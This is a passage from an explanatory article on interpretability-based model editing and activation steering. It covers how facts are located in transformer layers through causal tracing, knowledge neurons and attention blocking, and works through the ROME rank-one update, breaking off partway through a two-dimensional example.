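# Editing facts and steering behaviour in language models with interpretability findings

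## What editing and steering change inside a language model

Model editing and activation steering both change a language model's output by intervening on its internal computation. Model editing changes some of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that the model states a different fact. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the vectors the model computes while processing text, so that its behaviour shifts, for instance towards more honest answers. Both methods grew out of interpretability research, which tries to find out what information different parts of a neural network carry. Editing requires some idea of where the model stores a fact, and steering requires some idea of how it represents a trait, but researchers disagree about both.

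### From a prompt to a prediction

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) report in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that GPT models reliably complete a sentence about the Space Needle's city with "Seattle". They write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). The prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" contains the subject and relation, and the model produces the object.

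The prompt first becomes a row of tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "Needle" may turn into "Need" and "le". The model swaps each token for a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. From then on every token has its own running vector, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token $i$ after layer $l$, then

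$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $m$ the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles from the AI company Anthropic, describes both parts as "reading" from the stream, by multiplying it with a weight matrix, and "writing" to it by addition. A layer can therefore only add to the stream, although what it adds may cancel something already there.

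Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it forms a weighted mix of vectors derived only from that token and the ones before it. The final token, "of", can therefore take up information about the Space Needle. At "le", the last token of the subject's name, attention can draw on the whole name but not on the question that follows, so whatever the model computes there about the tower cannot depend on the word "city".

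The MLP processes each token's vector separately:

$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,\sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)})\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales the vector, $W_{fc}$ maps it to a longer one, typically four times as long, the nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets negative entries to zero or close to it, and $W_{proj}$ maps the result back to the width of the stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) reports that MLP layers, which consist mostly of these two matrices, hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and that attention holds the rest.

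After the last layer, the model takes only the last token's vector, scores it against a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. "Seattle" gets the highest probability. To write a longer text, the model appends the chosen token and runs again.

### Weights and activations

The weights, written $W$ above, stay the same for every prompt, while the model computes the activations, written $h$, $a$ or $m$, afresh for each input. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates how the two relate with a hypothetical example. One neuron in an MLP becomes active when the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, another stands for "in San Francisco", and a single large weight connects them. The weight is always stored in the model, but it passes activation to the second neuron only when the text mentions the bridge.

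To edit is to change that weight. Anyone who saves the file and passes it on passes on the edit too, and it is in force for every later input. To steer is to add something to an activation during the run, in the simplest case

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

with $v$ a steering vector, a direction that stands for some behaviour, and $\alpha$ the steering strength. Once the program stops adding $\alpha v$, the model computes exactly what it did before. (Text that it has already generated under steering stays in the conversation, however, and goes on influencing what follows.)

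The distinction between editing and steering does not always match the distinction between facts and behaviour. An early method for changing facts, the "knowledge neurons" method of Dai and colleagues, intervened on activations by switching off selected MLP neurons while the model ran. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) includes methods that make a behavioural change permanent by finding a direction for honesty and then training a small set of extra weights to push activations along it.

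### MLP layers as key-value memories

Why should anybody expect to find a fact in an MLP layer? Geva and colleagues began with the algebra. Leaving aside bias terms and rescaling, one can write the layer as a sum over its neurons:

$$FF(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each neuron has a row $k_i$ in the first matrix and a row $v_i$ in the second. The product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the input matches $k_i$, and applying the nonlinearity $f$ to it gives the amount of $v_i$ added to the output. This is nearly the formula for a key-value memory, which uses a key to look up the value stored under it. For example, one key responds to texts that describe a period of time and end with "a", and its value favours "while" as the next word.

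They tested the idea on a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs in every layer. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they retrieved the 25 training passages that matched best and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A pattern had to occur in only three of the 25 passages to count, but 65 to 80 per cent of all passages fit at least one. The evidence for the values was weaker. In the first ten layers, the word a value promoted most almost never matched the word that followed the key's best-matching passage. In the upper layers, agreement rose to 3.5 per cent, which is low but thousands of times better than chance. Each layer also combined many pairs to make its prediction. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of them, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every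 individual pair.

Meng and colleagues define keys and values differently, and their editing method uses their definition. They treat $W_{proj}$ as one memory for whole vectors. The key $k$ is the entire vector that enters $W_{proj}$, spread over all the neurons, and the value is the output, $W_{proj}k$. Suppose the key for the Space Needle is $(1, 0)$ and the key for the Eiffel Tower is $(0, 1)$. The first column of the matrix is then the Space Needle's value, and replacing it leaves the Eiffel Tower's value unchanged. But if the Eiffel Tower's key is $(0.6, 0.8)$, its value includes 0.6 times the first column, so any change made to that column for the Space Needle also changes the Eiffel Tower's value. Because real keys overlap, Meng and colleagues' method for adding a new pair, a rank-one update of the matrix, has to keep this interference small.

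The general picture has considerable support. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites a line of probing and editing studies as strong evidence that facts reside in MLP layers. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Ye, Suzuki and colleagues compared the layers' own key-value pairs in five models with the features of sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active components. The two scored similarly on interpretability, and the comparison covered newer models whose MLPs have a more complicated, gated nonlinearity. Such scores should be interpreted cautiously, though. On a test of how well features predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment, the pairs in Google's Gemma-2-2B scored 0.83, and those in a transformer with random weights, which has stored nothing, scored 0.80.

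Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the main challenge to the thesis in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, calling it "at best, an oversimplification". They applied the method of Dai and colleagues to the language model BERT and traced a form of grammatical agreement to two neurons, one for "this" and "that" and the other for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it had the same effect on "scattered", which is not plural but often occurs with plural nouns. The suppression seldom changed the model's choice, flipping at most 5.2 per cent of answers across the agreement tests they report. They also used Meng and colleagues' method to edit GPT-2 XL to say that the capital of Canada is Rome. Given "Rome is the capital of", the edited model still continued with Italy. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights hold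 patterns of which token follows which, and that these patterns should not be called knowledge.

Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged part of this. In their account, a model stores an association in one direction only, so changing both a statement and its converse takes two edits. Niu and colleagues mainly doubt that the model has a single entry for "the capital of Canada" that every phrasing depends on. They cast less doubt on whether MLP weights affect which city the model names. Without a single entry, one edit may change the model's answer to one phrasing but not to another.

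### Concepts as directions

Steering assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. The textbook example comes from word vectors, where adding a fixed male-to-female vector to the vector for "king" gives a vector near "queen". If honesty or sentiment works the same way, one can measure it by projecting an activation onto its direction and increase it by adding that direction to the activation. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of such techniques, states that they are built on this hypothesis.

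How much of the linear representation hypothesis is true depends on how it is stated. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues distinguish a strong version, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. The evidence they collect contradicts the strong version. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and several models place the numbers they add on a spiral. No result could refute the weak version, because it allows for features that are not represented as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that the name covers a family of hypotheses.

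Lee and colleagues propose asking only about one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. The choice of feature affects the result. A linear classifier trained on the activations of a model of the board game Othello could tell black pieces from white ones only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but it could tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's 99 per cent of the time. In the models studied, the step from a country to its capital is roughly linear, while the step from a company to its chief executive is not, apparently because training texts mention companies and their chief executives together less often.

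People often confuse two claims: that a linear formula can read a feature from a model's activations, and that the model uses the feature in that form to produce its output. A classifier can support only the first claim. Steering tests the second, because if adding the feature's direction to the activations changes the output in the expected way, the later layers must respond to that direction. The mathematical results that derive linear structure from the way models are trained apply to the last layer, but experimenters find the clearest directions and the strongest steering in the middle layers. Nobody has a settled explanation for this difference.

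*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if features are stored and read out linearly. With that many features, most must overlap slightly with others, because a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. Adding a vector to steer the model along one feature will therefore slightly change the readings of many others.

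### Beside prompting and fine-tuning

Most people who want a model to behave differently change the prompt or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Editing and steering are less common, and the four methods differ in what they change.

| Method | What changes | Access needed | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | Permission to send text | Remove the text |
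| Fine-tuning | Many weights, or a small added set, through further training | The weights, or a training service run by the provider | Reload the old weights or detach the added set |
| Editing | Selected weights, usually in a few MLP matrices | Read and write access to the weights | Restore the old matrices |
| Steering | Activations, during the run | Control over the program that runs the model | Stop adding the vector |

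A customer who can use a model only through a chat window can do the first and perhaps the second. Only a person or company that holds the model's weights can edit or steer it.

The main reasons to edit a model rather than fine-tune it are that fine-tuning can take heavy computation and, because nothing constrains how the weights change, can erase knowledge the model already had (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023, *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*). That paper uses "editing" broadly, to include methods that leave the original weights alone and store new facts in an added memory. Wehner and colleagues claim that steering needs few examples, adds almost no computation, and lets an operator adjust it from one request to the next. They also judge that it tends to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning, but they list reliability and the preservation of general abilities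 among the things that must improve before steering is usable in practice.

### What counts as success

Suppose an editor wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. The edit has efficacy if the model now completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris". It generalises if the change holds for other wordings, such as a question about where to fly to see the Space Needle. It is specific if other facts stay the same, such as Pike Place Market being in Seattle. Some papers call these properties reliability, generality and locality. On their paper's project page, Meng and colleagues treat generalisation and specificity as what distinguishes knowing a fact from merely repeating a sentence.

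Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test edits. It contains 21,919 false statements, each with about two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer is still correct. Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. This test is weaker than it sounds, because an edit from Seattle to Paris would pass with Paris at 2 per cent and Seattle at 1 per cent, even if a third word were more probable than either.

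The efficacy, generalisation and specificity scores are informative only when read together. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL on each false statement, efficacy was 100 per cent and generalisation 87.9 per cent. But specificity, the share of neighbouring subjects for which the model ranked the right answer above the false one, fell from 78.1 per cent to 40.4. When they limited how much the weights could change, specificity recovered to 70.3 per cent but generalisation fell to 48.7. The choice of subjects used to test specificity matters as much. An older test uses an unrelated fact drawn at random. Every method they tried scored between 23 and 25 per cent on it, about the same as the unedited model, because damage from an edit tends to fall on closely related subjects.

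The same terms apply to steering, with some adjustment. Efficacy is how much behaviour shifts on the kind of prompt researchers used to build the vector, and generalisation is how much it shifts on other kinds. Instead of specificity, researchers mostly discuss side effects. For example, a vector that makes answers more honest should not also make them ungrammatical.

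## Locating where a fact is recalled

To rewrite a fact in a model's weights, researchers must choose which weights to change. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers, and it is hard to tell from their values alone which ones matter for recalling a fact about the Space Needle. Researchers therefore interfere with the model's activations and check whether it loses or regains the right answer.

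### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known procedure of this kind for facts, causal tracing. It runs the model on the same prompt three times.

In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual, and the program saves the activation at every token and layer. $\mathbb{P}[o]$ is the probability the model gives to the right object $o$, "Seattle".

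In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before they enter the first layer. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the token vectors. The rest of the computation proceeds normally, but the model has lost much of the information about which building the prompt concerns, so the probability of "Seattle" drops to $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$.

The third run starts with the same noise. At one chosen token $i$ and layer $l$, however, the program overwrites the damaged vector with the one it saved in the clean run, and lets the model compute onwards from there. The probability is now $\mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o]$. Two differences summarise the result:

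$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o], \qquad \text{IE} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

The total effect (TE) is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect (IE) is how much restoring a single vector raises it again. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a grid of indirect effects.

Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, with ten noise samples per fact. The noise cut the average probability of the correct object from about 27 per cent to about 8.5, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss. Strong effects also appeared in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which the researchers expected because the model's prediction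 is computed there.

The vector at layer 15 is the residual stream, which contains everything the earlier layers have added. We therefore cannot tell from its indirect effect which of them supplied "Seattle", or whether attention or an MLP did. Meng and colleagues also restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring a single output did almost nothing, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once. On the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. At the end of the prompt, attention had the larger effect.

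A further test restored a clean vector on the last subject token but froze the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. If the restored vector acts through the MLPs above it, freezing them should cancel its benefit. This happened for vectors restored in the lowest layers, but those restored in higher layers kept most of their effect, which suggests that the MLPs had already made their contribution by then. Freezing attention produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

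From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that the MLPs in the middle layers receive a vector that identifies the subject and return properties the model has memorised about it. In their account, these properties accumulate in the residual stream at the subject's last token, and attention in the higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle-layer MLPs could store any fact, and they tested this idea with their editing method, ROME.

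The averages hide a lot of variation. The model's answer that Microsoft makes Windows Media Player depends on "Windows", and its answer about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric depends on "Mitsubishi". The last token of the name matters little in either case. The model's answer about where Madame de Montesson died depends mainly on "Madame", so it looks more like a guess from a French title than a memory of the person.

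### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for something much smaller than a layer. They worked with BERT, a model that fills in blanks, as in "The capital of Ireland is __". The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. For every neuron they computed

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

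where $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's actual activation and $P(\cdot)$ is the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron takes a given value. The formula turns the neuron up from zero to its actual value and adds up the resulting changes in probability. Because only one neuron moves, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the probability that the model would lose if somebody switched that neuron off. Dai and colleagues approximated it in 20 steps.

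Some high-scoring neurons respond to the wording of a prompt rather than to the fact. To filter them out, the researchers scored neurons on several rewordings of each fact and kept only those that scored highly on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. That figure partly reflects their choice of cut-off, which they adjusted for each relation until the average lay between two and five.

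Setting the chosen neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 per cent. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active changed it by less than 2 per cent either way. Each set of neurons may not be specific to a single fact, however. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two with different relations shared almost none, so some of these neurons may have more to do with capitals in general than with Dublin. Niu and colleagues later found that the same method picks out neurons for grammatical patterns, which fits this interpretation.

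Most of the knowledge neurons lie in BERT's top layers, whereas causal tracing points to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. These results don't directly contradict each other, because Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank, where the model produces its answer, and not at the subject's tokens. Causal tracing also finds effects in late layers at the position where the model produces its answer.

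### Blocking attention

Causal tracing and knowledge neurons both look for locations in the model, whereas Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information travels between tokens. In "Beats Music is owned by", the model has to predict "Apple" at the token "by". Anything it has computed about Beats Music at the subject's tokens can reach "by" only through attention. They blocked this route by setting the attention from the last token to the subject's tokens to zero, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They blocked several layers together, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, because information might otherwise pass through a neighbouring layer. Some may still have passed through layers below the block.

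Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. The model seems to pass on the relation ("is owned by") first, then the information about the subject. The method tests, in the paper's words, "where critical information *propagates* rather than where it is *located*".

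Scoring the vector at the subject's last token against the vocabulary, as the model does with its final vector, gives an indication of what information the model has gathered by that point. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling the output of ten early MLPs at that token reduced this share by about 88 per cent, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

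This supports Meng and colleagues' view of the role of MLPs, although it places much of that role in earlier layers. It gives less support to their view of attention. In 68 per cent of the prompts, the model's final answer was the top word in some attention layer's output at the last token. The same answer ranked only about thousandth on average in the subject's vector, so attention must have picked it out from many candidates. For 30 per cent of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39 per cent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) whose weights link the subject to the answer. Such links would be unnecessary if attention only copied what the MLPs had recalled.

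### Choices that change the answer

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways to corrupt a subject: adding noise and swapping in a similar subject, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". They built 145 such pairs and restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time. With noise, the effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had found, but the peak no longer stood out when subjects were swapped. Across different window widths, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

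Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces vectors unlike any that occurred in training, and so breaks mechanisms that would otherwise work. Their evidence is tentative and comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small has to name the right person in a sentence. One attention head that helps with this task appeared to hurt performance under noise. They do not dismiss results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak.

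The two kinds of corruption also test for different information. After a swap to the Colosseum, the prompt still names a famous European landmark, so a restored vector can only bring back what separates Paris from Rome. Noise may also destroy the information that the subject is a landmark. A vector that restores only this information could raise the probability of every famous city, including the right one. Part of the peak under noise may therefore reflect the subject's general category.

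The results also depend on how the effect is measured. Zhang and Nanda recommend using the difference between two logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. Here, that is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Using probabilities can miss components that work against the right answer, because a probability that is already low has little room to fall. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses a logit difference for mixture-of-experts models, in which every MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs and each token passes through only a few of them. For the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", it compares the logits for "Virginia" and "Milan".

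The noise must also be large enough. When Meng and colleagues reduced it to one standard deviation, the total effect became so small that they could hardly see any indirect effects. The pattern held under other changes, such as also adding noise to the token after the subject.

The width of the restored window also affects how to interpret a peak. A peak "at layer 17" for MLPs means that restoring layers 13 to 22 together worked best. Those ten layers are about a fifth of GPT-2 XL, but they would be more than half of a 16-layer model. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a window produces a more pronounced peak than restoring its layers one by one and adding up the effects. The layers evidently have more effect together than separately, so a sharp peak for a window isn't evidence that any single layer in it holds the fact.

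Restoring a component and removing it can also give different results. If two layers can each supply "Seattle", restoring either one brings the answer back, but removing either one changes nothing. Restoration shows that a component is enough to help a damaged model, while removal shows whether an intact model can do without it. The knowledge-neuron and blocked-attention experiments are removal tests and causal tracing is a restoration test, so there was little reason to expect their results to match exactly.

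### Newer models

Most of this work used GPT-2 and its close relatives. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 facts per model, in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* In the GPT and LLaMA models they highlighted, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token did the most to recover the correct answer. In the highlighted Qwen and DeepSeek models, restoring early attention outputs had the larger effect. The DeepSeek models are versions of Qwen or LLaMA and tended to follow the pattern of the model they came from.

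Choe and colleagues then ran the opposite test, restoring a clean vector but keeping either attention or the MLP at its corrupted values in the layer where that part's effects had been most concentrated. The table gives the share of the indirect effect that this removed.

| Model | Attention kept corrupted | MLP kept corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
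| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, attention hardly matters in the two models where restoring attention had helped so much. Choe and colleagues conclude that the test fails to suppress attention, because information can bypass a single corrupted layer. When they cancelled the output of five attention layers in a row, the two models produced far fewer words related to the subject. They infer that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

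That conclusion seems too strong. The MLP column is as high for Qwen as for the other models, and Choe and colleagues describe attention and MLPs as working jointly across the larger Qwen models. One of the LLaMA models also lost most when they blocked early attention. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models, including Qwen and Dream, a model that started from Qwen's weights but fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In all four, the main early effect was in the MLPs at the last subject token, and cancelling the MLPs confirmed this. Qwen and Dream also showed a secondary effect of early attention. Most likely, Qwen relies on attention more than GPT-2 XL does, but its facts are still stored in the MLPs.

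In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) test which layers of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B must process the subject's vectors before the model can answer a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first find the earliest layer after which the vectors for "Angela Merkel" need no more processing, by copying the vectors from that layer into all higher ones and checking that the model still answers "German". Below that layer, they skip as many layers as they can, filling the skipped ones with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the answer changes to "English", they have skipped too much. The remaining layers form a path, and the model needs each of them to answer correctly.

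They applied this to 2,000 facts per model. On average, the subject was ready by about layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, and almost all facts needed several layers. The term "non-contiguous" in the title applies mainly to Qwen, where 79 per cent of the paths skipped at least one layer. Only 33 per cent did in LLaMA, so most of its paths ran through every early layer until the subject was ready.

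When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into higher layers, they found a second path for about 80 per cent of the facts in both models. These paths ended much deeper, around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. The depth depended partly on the corruption. Without the activations from the Bill Gates prompt in the skipped layers, LLaMA's second paths ended around layer 18, although they were about as long as before. Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the models normally use these deeper paths or whether the paths are remnants of training. Either way, if a model can compute the same fact by two routes, removing a layer will often leave the answer unchanged and make that layer seem unimportant.

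### Three claims behind "located"

Researchers who report that they have located a fact may be making one of three claims.

The weakest claim about where a model recalls a fact is that the fact can be read from the activations at some place. Geva and colleagues showed this by finding words about Iron Man in the vector at the subject's last token. But whatever an early layer writes into the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. Reading "Marvel" at layer 40 is therefore little evidence about that layer's weights, and it does not show that the model uses the information.

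The second, causal claim is that intervening on the activations at that place changes the answer. Causal tracing provides evidence that these activations are sufficient to recover the answer, and removal tests provide evidence that they are necessary, but a single experiment can support one more strongly than the other. When Hochman and colleagues let LLaMA complete a path and then replaced the subject's vectors with those for another person, the model lost the right answer in 99.5 per cent of cases. When they supplied only the finished vectors and replaced everything before them, the model recovered the answer in 55.5 per cent. The finished vectors were nearly always necessary but often not sufficient, because later tokens had also used information from the subject at earlier layers.

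The third claim is that changing the weights there changes the fact. Dai and colleagues tested this by subtracting the old answer's vector from the value vector of each of their neurons and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34 per cent of cases, and in none when they altered the same number of random neurons. Those weights can clearly influence the answer, but an edit may succeed by overriding a fact that other layers still supply. So only editing can show whether causal tracing picks out good layers to edit. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works when it changes a step that the subject's vector has to pass through, whether or not the model stores the fact there.

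## Writing a new fact into the weights

Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test what causal tracing had suggested. ROME rewrites a fact by changing a single matrix. In GPT-2 XL they chose the matrix $W_{proj}$ in layer 18, close to where restoring MLP outputs had helped most. This 1,600 by 6,400 matrix holds about 10 million of the model's 1.5 billion weights. ROME is one of the locate-then-edit methods, which first pick weights thought to hold a fact and then change them.

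Suppose the new fact is that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME computes a key that stands for the Space Needle and a value that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix $W$ so that $W$ returns the new value for that key while its outputs for other keys change as little as possible. One edit takes about two seconds on a single graphics processor.

### Computing the key

The key is the vector that enters $W$ when the model processes the last token of "Space Needle". Because of attention, this vector varies with whatever text comes before the name. Meng and colleagues therefore let the model generate short random texts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, put each one in front of the subject $s$, and average the resulting keys:

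$$k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Their implementation uses 20 such prefixes, half five tokens long and half ten. Leaving the prefixes out lowered the method's overall test score from 89.2 to 86.1, while using more or longer ones made almost no difference.

The prefixes vary the context but not the subject's name. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) reports that keys vary even between equivalent ways of naming a subject, such as rephrasings of "Slovenia" in LLaMA-2-7B. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an edit that wrote a false fact about where cheese comes from into GPT-2. The model's answer for "fromage" did not change, but its answers for some cheeses, such as cheddar or feta, sometimes did. These results depended a good deal on the prompts, but they suggest that an edit affects whatever has a similar key, which only partly matches what a person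 would call the concept of cheese.

### Finding the value

The key comes from the subject's last token, so it contains no information about the question that follows. The matrix will therefore return the new value whenever a text mentions the Space Needle. That value must encode the tower's location as Paris and keep the other information that the old value supplied.

Meng and colleagues find such a value by gradient descent. They replace the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$ and adjust $z$ in up to 20 steps to reduce

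$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log \mathbb{P}_z[o^* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; D_{KL}\big(\mathbb{P}_z[\,\cdot \mid p'] \,\big\|\, \mathbb{P}[\,\cdot \mid p']\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place, and $\mathbb{P}$ is its normal prediction. The first term is small when the model gives the new object $o^*$, "Paris", a high probability after the prompt $p$, again with various prefixes in front. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It compares the model's predictions with and without $z$ after a second prompt $p'$, "Space Needle is a". If the model would normally continue with "tower", it should still do so. The search changes no weights, and the best $z$ becomes the value $v$.

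One short prompt cannot protect everything the model associates with a subject. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that Microsoft had developed the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model once described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. They call this "essence drift", and saw less of it in the larger GPT-J. The new object can also appear in completions about unrelated subjects. *But is it really in Rome* cites an example from a hackathon project in which an edit had changed the Louvre's location to Rome. Given "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", the edited model continued with "Rome".

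### Inserting the pair

Let the columns of $K$ be the keys for which the matrix already stores values, and let the columns of $V$ be those values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made $W$ the best least-squares fit, the matrix that minimises $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero shows that such a matrix satisfies

$$WKK^T = VK^T$$

The edited matrix $W'$ should minimise the same error, but under the condition that $W'k = v$. A Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $\Lambda$, builds the condition into the problem:

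$$L(W', \Lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|W'K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^T(W'k - v)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero gives $W'KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k^T$. Subtracting the equation for the old matrix removes $V$, which nobody knows. With $C = KK^T$, what remains is $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k^T$, and therefore

$$W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k)^T$$

Putting this into the condition $W'k = v$ fixes the multiplier:

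$$\Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^T k}$$

The numerator is the value the edit should produce minus the value the matrix currently returns. The update has rank one, so every row is a multiple of the same row vector, $(C^{-1}k)^T$. About 8,000 numbers determine the update, but it can change all 10 million entries of the matrix.

The matrix $C$ protects the outputs for keys that the model already uses. Because $W$ is the best fit, the error of any other matrix splits into two parts:

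$$\|W'K - V\|^2 = \|WK - V\|^2 + \|(W' - W)K\|^2$$

The edit cannot affect the first part, so ROME minimises the second, the total squared change in the outputs for existing keys. In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) state the aim of such methods directly as keeping those outputs constant. The derivation then no longer needs the doubtful assumption that training left $W$ as a perfect least-squares fit.

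Because nobody has a list of the keys in $K$ either, Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from the keys that arise when the model reads Wikipedia, using all kinds of tokens, not only names. (The scale of $C$ cancels out in the update, so an average over a sample is enough.) The estimate gives the most protection to directions that are common among keys in ordinary text. It does not single out particular facts, so a rarely mentioned building whose key is close to the Space Needle's gets little protection.

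Each key has 6,400 entries, so $C$ has an inverse only if the sample contains at least 6,400 independent keys. Gupta, Lu and colleagues found that samples of about this minimum size led to worse edits. MEMIT, the successor to ROME for making many edits at once, originally used 44 million keys per layer, but twice the minimum gave nearly the same scores in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Llama-2-7B needed about ten times the minimum for reliable results. The researchers did not check how the smaller samples affected the models' other abilities.

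### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that keys and values have only two entries and that $W$ is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The sample of ordinary text contains the key $(1, 0)$ four times and the key $(0, 1)$ once, so

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edit should make the key $k = (1, 1)$ return $v = (3, 1)$. At present it returns $(1, 1)$, so $v - Wk = (2, 0)$. Dividing the entries of $k$ by 4 and 1 gives $C^{-1}k = (0.25, 1)$, whose product with $k$ is 1.25. Hence $\Lambda = (2, 0)/1.25 = (1.6, 0)$, and the update is

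$$\Lambda (C^{-1}k)^T = \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 1.6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding it to $W$ gives

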